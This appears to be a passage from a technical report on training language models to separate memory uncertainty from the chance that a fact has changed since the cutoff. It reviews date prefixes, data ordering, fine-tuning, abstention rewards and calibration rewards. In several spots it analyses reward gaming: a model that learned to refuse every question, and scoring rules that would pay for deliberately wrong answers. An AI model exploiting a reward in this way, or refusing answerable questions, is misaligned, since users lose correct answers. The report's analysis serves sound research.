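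The list stops at GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, so it doesn't cover the newest models, such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. A developer may also have measured calibration even if its model reports don't include the metric. For example, OpenAI compared stated confidence with accuracy in its separate SimpleQA study.

Hu and colleagues want every benchmark result to include a measure such as ECE or the Brier score. If developers did this only for SimpleQA and similar tests, they would report only memory uncertainty. To cover change uncertainty, a report could add the model's forecasts of whether each answer will still be correct six, twelve and twenty-four months after the cutoff. The developer couldn't grade most of these forecasts at release, but anyone with a dated record of the answers could grade them later.

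## Training a model to separate the two uncertainties

A developer can work on the problem at several stages of training. Pretraining determines what a model remembers and how firmly it connects facts with dates. Fine-tuning on chosen questions and answers can change which remembered answer the model gives. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, which can change how confident the model is.

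### Putting the year before the text

Ordinary training text says that LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers and also that he plays for the Lakers. A model that doesn't know when each sentence was written can only spread its probability over both. Dhingra and colleagues called this averaging, and their 2021 remedy was to put the year before each text, as in "year: 2014". The model then learns the probability of a missing word given both the sentence and the year:

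P(word | text, year)

Researchers continued training T5, a Google model with about 740 million parameters, on a million news articles from each year between 2010 and 2018. They hid names and dates in the sentences for the model to fill in. They trained one version with the year given alongside each article and another on the same articles without it. For comparison, they trained nine models, one per year.

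The table shows scores for recalled facts on TempLAMA, where higher is better, and perplexity on news, where lower is better.

| | Facts, 2010–18 | Facts, 2019–20 | News perplexity, 2010–18 | News perplexity, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No year | 28.1 | 19.8 | 11.68 | 14.37 |
| Nine yearly models | 28.5 | 21.8 | 13.62 | 23.30 |
| Year before each text | 29.6 | 22.2 | 11.33 | 13.58 |

The gains are modest, but the year prefix did correct some outdated answers. Asked who chaired the Federal Reserve in 2019, the model without year prefixes named Janet Yellen, while the model with them correctly named Jerome Powell. The benefit also varied with model size, with no improvement on TempLAMA for a 110-million-parameter model and a 2.1-point gain for an 11-billion-parameter one.

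No version predicted any fact that changed after 2018. The dated model scored better for 2019 and 2020 because it more reliably kept giving the same answers for facts that had not changed.

The dated model also learned something about how long facts last, without being trained to. Dhingra and colleagues took answers that were right in 2018 and moved the year in the prompt from 2019 to 2029. The model's confidence fell faster for facts with several answers on record than for facts with only one. In a second test, with 86 handwritten queries, its uncertainty grew most for things that change often, such as the location of the NBA All-Star Game. But after 2022 it also became less certain about the location of the Space Needle, which is fixed. Dhingra and colleagues acknowledge that this measure mixes different kinds of uncertainty, since a question with more possible answers scores higher regardless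 of what the model has memorized.

The prefix is also only a rough guide to when a fact was true. An article from 2014 may be about 1990 or an event planned for 2016. Only about 4% of the news sentences named a year between 2010 and 2018, so the model had to rely on the publication date for the rest.

A crawler's collection date would be worse, because old pages stay online for years. Oh and colleagues found that adding a single, correct collection date to prompts made three of five models less accurate.

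### Shuffled or chronological order

Later work has split the training text by date or changed its order. In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained separate small models on two-year slices of text from 2013 to 2024 and combined their predictions. For a question with a date, the system switches off every model whose slice ends after that date. This cut errors from using later knowledge by up to 15%. The method helps with questions about the past, but not with changes that happen after the training data ends.

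*Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training* (Pilchen, Fabre and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained on text in the usual shuffled order with models trained on text in chronological order. The shuffled models' factual knowledge often lagged years behind their newest training data, while chronological training let models learn the most recent facts.

A model trained on data in chronological order may hardly learn to use dates. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, trained models with 110 to 682 million parameters on invented biographies covering 2000 to 2024, many of which began with the year. The models trained in chronological order answered well about the period they had just seen but badly about others, while those trained on the same records in shuffled order did well on every year.

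The reason is how much the year helps the model predict the next word during training:

loss without the year − loss with the year = MI(value; year | fact)

MI, or mutual information, measures how much the year reveals about the value once the model has identified the fact. Suppose someone worked for one company until 2012 and for another afterwards, with equally many records of each. In shuffled text, a model that ignores the year can do no better than assign each employer a probability of 50%, which gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, per record. Using the year removes that loss. In chronological text, almost every stretch of the person's records contains just one employer, so the year adds almost no information and training does little to teach the model to use it.

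Chronological models did learn new or corrected facts faster, in 27 to 58% fewer steps. Zhao and Zhu therefore propose a mixed order that preserves stable historical knowledge and makes recent knowledge quick to update. Dated text in shuffled order looks like the better starting point for separating the two uncertainties, because a model has to connect answers with dates before it can judge whether its answer was right at the cutoff.

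Training on dated text alone may make a model worse at handling short, undated prompts. In experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that putting information about a text in front of it during training helped with long prompts but could hurt with short ones. Models trained this way became worse at inferring the missing information from a few words. Most questions people ask are short and undated, so a model trained on dated text should probably also get the date in its prompt.

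Training order can also leave a trace in a model's activations. *Fresh in memory* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on six datasets in turn. Its activations lay along a line, with the most recently learned data at one end and data it had never seen at the other. Thirty more passes over all the data mixed together didn't erase the pattern. A memory forecast could use the difference between seen and unseen data. The order gives information about calendar time only if the developer fed in the text chronologically.

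### Fine-tuning toward a chosen year

In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) tried to make an already trained model answer with facts from the right year. They used Wikipedia tables to build 20,148 questions, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama-2 70B had a training cutoff of September 2022, but its answers best matched the facts of 2019.

They compared three ways of moving it toward 2022:

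- **Prompting:** the prompt contains "as of year 2022, the answer is" and five examples.
- **Target-year fine-tuning:** the model trains on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers and no date in the prompt.
- **Adaptive fine-tuning:** the model trains on the newest answer it seems to know for each question, and states the year that answer comes from.

The scores measure word overlap with the right answer, out of 100.

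| | Overlap with the 2022 answer | Overlap with the best-matching year's answer |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompting | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Target-year fine-tuning | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 25.7 | 57.9 |

The second column barely changes, which suggests that the model mainly learned to choose a different stored answer. Fine-tuning beat prompting by only half a point, so its main advantage is that users don't have to supply a date or examples.

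Target-year fine-tuning reduces one kind of memory error, in which a model gives an older answer even though it has also learned a newer one. It doesn't teach the model to doubt whether the answer has changed since the target year. A model tuned to 2022 will give the 2022 answer just as readily in 2026.

Adaptive fine-tuning comes closer to separating the two uncertainties. For each training question, the researchers went back year by year from the cutoff until one of ten sampled answers matched the right answer for that year. They then trained the model to begin with "Based on my latest knowledge for this question from year…" and fill in the year. The model therefore dates its answer, and the year shows how far back it had to go. The scores cover only the answer, so they don't show how often the stated year was right. The model also gives no probability that the answer has since changed.

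### Learning to say "No Answer"

Another approach is to train a model to decline. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, did this with TimeQA, whose questions come with a long document and include some that the document can't answer. They first had OpenAI's o1 write out its reasoning for 2,119 of the easier questions and 1,045 of the harder ones, and fine-tuned small Qwen2.5 models on this reasoning. Then they used reinforcement learning with the following reward:

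| Model's response | The question has an answer | The question has no answer |
|---|---|---|
| An answer | 0 to 2, depending on how well it matches | 0 |
| "No Answer" | 0 | 1 |

The model got another 0.5 for using the required format.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave exactly the right response to 43.4% of the easier questions and 35.8% of the harder ones. GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, scored 40.0% and 30.0%. OpenAI's o4-mini did slightly better than the small model on both, with 44.1% and 37.1%.

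The model did less well at abstaining. On the easier set, it declined 123 of the 322 unanswerable questions but also 228 answerable ones, so about two in three of its refusals were mistakes.

Only 12.4% of the training questions were unanswerable, so the researchers raised that share to 50%. The model then declined all 2,866 test questions, and its score fell to 11.2%, the share of test questions that were unanswerable.

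The reward explains why this could happen. Let u be the share of unanswerable questions and g the average reward for trying to answer the others. Always declining earns u per question and always answering earns (1 − u)g, so declining pays better when

g < u / (1 − u)

With u = 0.124, declining scores better only if g is below 0.14. With u = 0.5, it scores better whenever g is below 1, which is half the maximum. A small model early in training can easily have a g that low, and declining is much easier to learn than reasoning about dates.

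The skill didn't carry over to other material either. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that doesn't focus on time, the original model declined to answer 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable questions, though it also declined many answerable ones. After reinforcement learning on the easier TimeQA questions, it declined 11 of the 1,531 unanswerable questions.

Even a model that abstained perfectly in this way wouldn't be predicting change. One of the paper's examples asks who Anna Karina's husband was from 1966 to 1967. GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre, whom she married later. The right response is "No Answer" because she was between marriages then, and later events can't change that.

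Suppose the document is a newspaper from January 2026 and someone asks in August who the UK prime minister is. The newspaper contains an answer, so a model trained to decline only when the document lacks one would name Keir Starmer without a caveat. The user needs to know who was prime minister in January, along with a separate estimate of whether that person still is.

### Rewarding honest confidence

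Reinforcement learning can also train a model to give a probability. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, start from the usual reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under that reward, a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and a confident mistake costs no more than a hesitant one. They subtract a Brier score, the squared error of a forecast introduced in the section on testing:

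reward = A − (q − A)²

Here A is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not, and q is the model's stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward works out to

p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating q = p. That reward is then p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be right, so sacrificing accuracy for calibration doesn't increase it.

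This doesn't hold for every scoring rule that rewards honesty. The logarithmic score has no upper limit on its penalty. If it replaced the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, even with honest confidence. The model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero, which would score 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Compared with training on correctness alone, the new reward cut calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy from 63.0% to 62.1%. On six other datasets, the new reward gave a calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for training on correctness alone and 0.40 for the original model. That is a large improvement, but an average gap of 21 points between confidence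 and accuracy is still large.

If the same reward uses the product of m and S as the model's confidence that the answer is right today, it contains no information about which forecast was at fault when the answer is wrong. Suppose a model asked in August 2026 who the UK prime minister is answers Keir Starmer, with m = 0.98 and S = 0.70. The answer is wrong, and the penalty is (0.98 × 0.70)² = 0.47. The model could sensibly cut the penalty to 0.24 by lowering S to 0.50, but lowering m to 0.70 would cut it by the same amount, even though the model's memory was perfect.

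Varying the query date helps a little, because when the query date is the cutoff itself, S must be 1 and a wrong answer must be a memory error. But a developer who includes such questions already supplies a separate label for memory. *RL-ARC* (2026), a later method in which the model also reports confidence in its reasoning, again compares the final confidence only with whether the answer was correct.

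### A recipe with two targets

No published system appears to have been trained on both targets. The following recipe combines the parts above with the two-forecast test from the previous section, and it is untested.

1. Collect facts with complete dated histories, as for the test.
2. Put the cutoff and a query date in the prompt. Ask for the answer as of the cutoff, the probability m that it is right, and the probability s that the fact has stayed the same until the query date.
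3. Set A to 1 if the answer matches the record at the cutoff. Set U to 1 if the recorded answer hasn't changed by the query date. A doesn't depend on the query date, while U does.
4. Repeat each question with several query dates, from the cutoff onward.
5. Reward each forecast against its own label: reward = A − (m − A)² − (s − U)²
6. Keep some kinds of fact, some later months and some elapsed times out of training, and test on those.

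Unlike the persistence score in the test, the last term in the reward applies to every question, including those on which the model's memory was wrong. If it counted only when the remembered answer was right, the model could sometimes get a higher reward by answering wrongly on purpose. Suppose an answer is 20% likely to be right, and the post is 50% likely to have changed hands. With honest forecasts, the expected reward would be 0.04 − 0.05 = −0.01, while a deliberately wrong answer with m = 0 would get 0. Applying the term to every question removes this incentive, because the choice of answer can't affect the term.

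Holding out elapsed times matters because a model can learn the right behavior for particular dates without learning how time works. *Engram Injection* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026), the closest system to this recipe, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on dated personal facts, such as a preference that changed from Boston to Seattle. The model received the current time as a set of numbers. At times used in training, it favored the old value before an update in 99% of cases and the new value after it in 95%.

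They then gave similar models a stricter test. The model had to write the right answer both before and after an update, at an elapsed time of seven days, which training had left out. It got none of the 62 pairs right. The same base model got 59 right when the prompt contained the full dated history, and all 62 when a search supplied four dated records. This system recalls which value applied when and doesn't forecast anything, so it covers only part of the problem. Still, the failure suggests that good results on the training dates may not carry over to other dates.

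### One training example

Take the model with a January 2026 cutoff and the history of the UK prime minister's post: Keir Starmer from 5 July 2024 to 20 July 2026, then Andy Burnham. The prompt gives the cutoff and a query date, and asks who was prime minister at the cutoff and for the two probabilities. The model produces several attempts, and a program scores them:

| Query date | Answer for January 2026 | m | s | A | U | Reward |
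|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2026 | Keir Starmer | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 15 August 2026 | Keir Starmer | 0.97 | 0.85 | 1 | 0 | 0.277 |
| 15 August 2026 | Keir Starmer | 0.97 | 0.60 | 1 | 0 | 0.639 |
| 15 August 2026 | Keir Starmer | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1 | 0 | 0.118 |
| 15 August 2026 | Ed Miliband | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | −0.450 |

For the second row, the calculation is 1 − (0.97 − 1)² − (0.85 − 0)² = 0.277. Training compares the attempts for August and makes the one in the third row more likely, because it kept its confidence in the memory and assigned a higher probability to a change.

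The products in the second and fourth rows are 0.82 and 0.51. Because "Keir Starmer" was wrong in August, a reward based on the final answer would have been higher in the fourth row, rewarding the model for doubting a correct memory.

One handover doesn't prove that 0.60 was a better forecast than 0.85. If 85% of similar posts stay unchanged over the same period, training on the other examples will move s back toward 0.85. The training set therefore needs many posts that changed hands independently.

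### What could go wrong

A developer who finishes a model four months after its cutoff has only four months of later changes to train on, so nobody can yet label a two-year forecast. Pretending that the cutoff was earlier doesn't solve this, because the model has already learned what happened next. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) gives the example of asking a model what year the Tokyo Olympics were scheduled for as of 2019. The answer is 2020, but a model may say 2021 because it has learned of the postponement. The developer could train on an older model's longer record, or use a separate duration model like Zhang and Choi's for the longer forecasts.

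Training a model on answers it never learned may teach it to state things it doesn't know. Zhao and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing questions that the model could already answer in at least some of ten attempts. The memory forecast also needs questions the model can't answer, because a model trained only on questions it gets right will learn to put m close to 1. A developer can include these harder questions safely by scoring the model's own answers without showing it the right ones.

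Training on change labels also teaches the model about recent events. A model penalized for trusting that Starmer was still in office in August learns something about what happened that month. If the test set includes his ministers, the model may then score well on them without being any better at forecasting. All posts in the same government should therefore go into the same set, either training or test.

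Zhou and colleagues' balanced training set produced a model that always declined to answer. Balancing changed and unchanged facts would cause a milder version of the same problem. If 10% of facts change over a year but half of those in the training set did, a model with no other information will learn to give every fact a 50% chance of having changed. Keeping the natural proportions avoids this. Permanent facts also belong in the training set, so that the model learns when to leave s at 1.

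Fine-tuning data can unintentionally change the year a model's answers reflect. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on Natural Questions, its answers shifted toward the facts of 2017, probably because the dataset's answers came from around then. Similarly, if a developer updates a model but reuses last year's two-target examples, the model may keep giving last year's answers and treating last year's cutoff as its own. The developer therefore needs to recalculate both targets for every new cutoff.

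That is harder when a model has several partial cutoffs, as some models in *LLMLagBench* do. The memory label could then penalize the model for not knowing changes it had little chance to learn, so the months between the cutoffs are best left out of training, as in testing.
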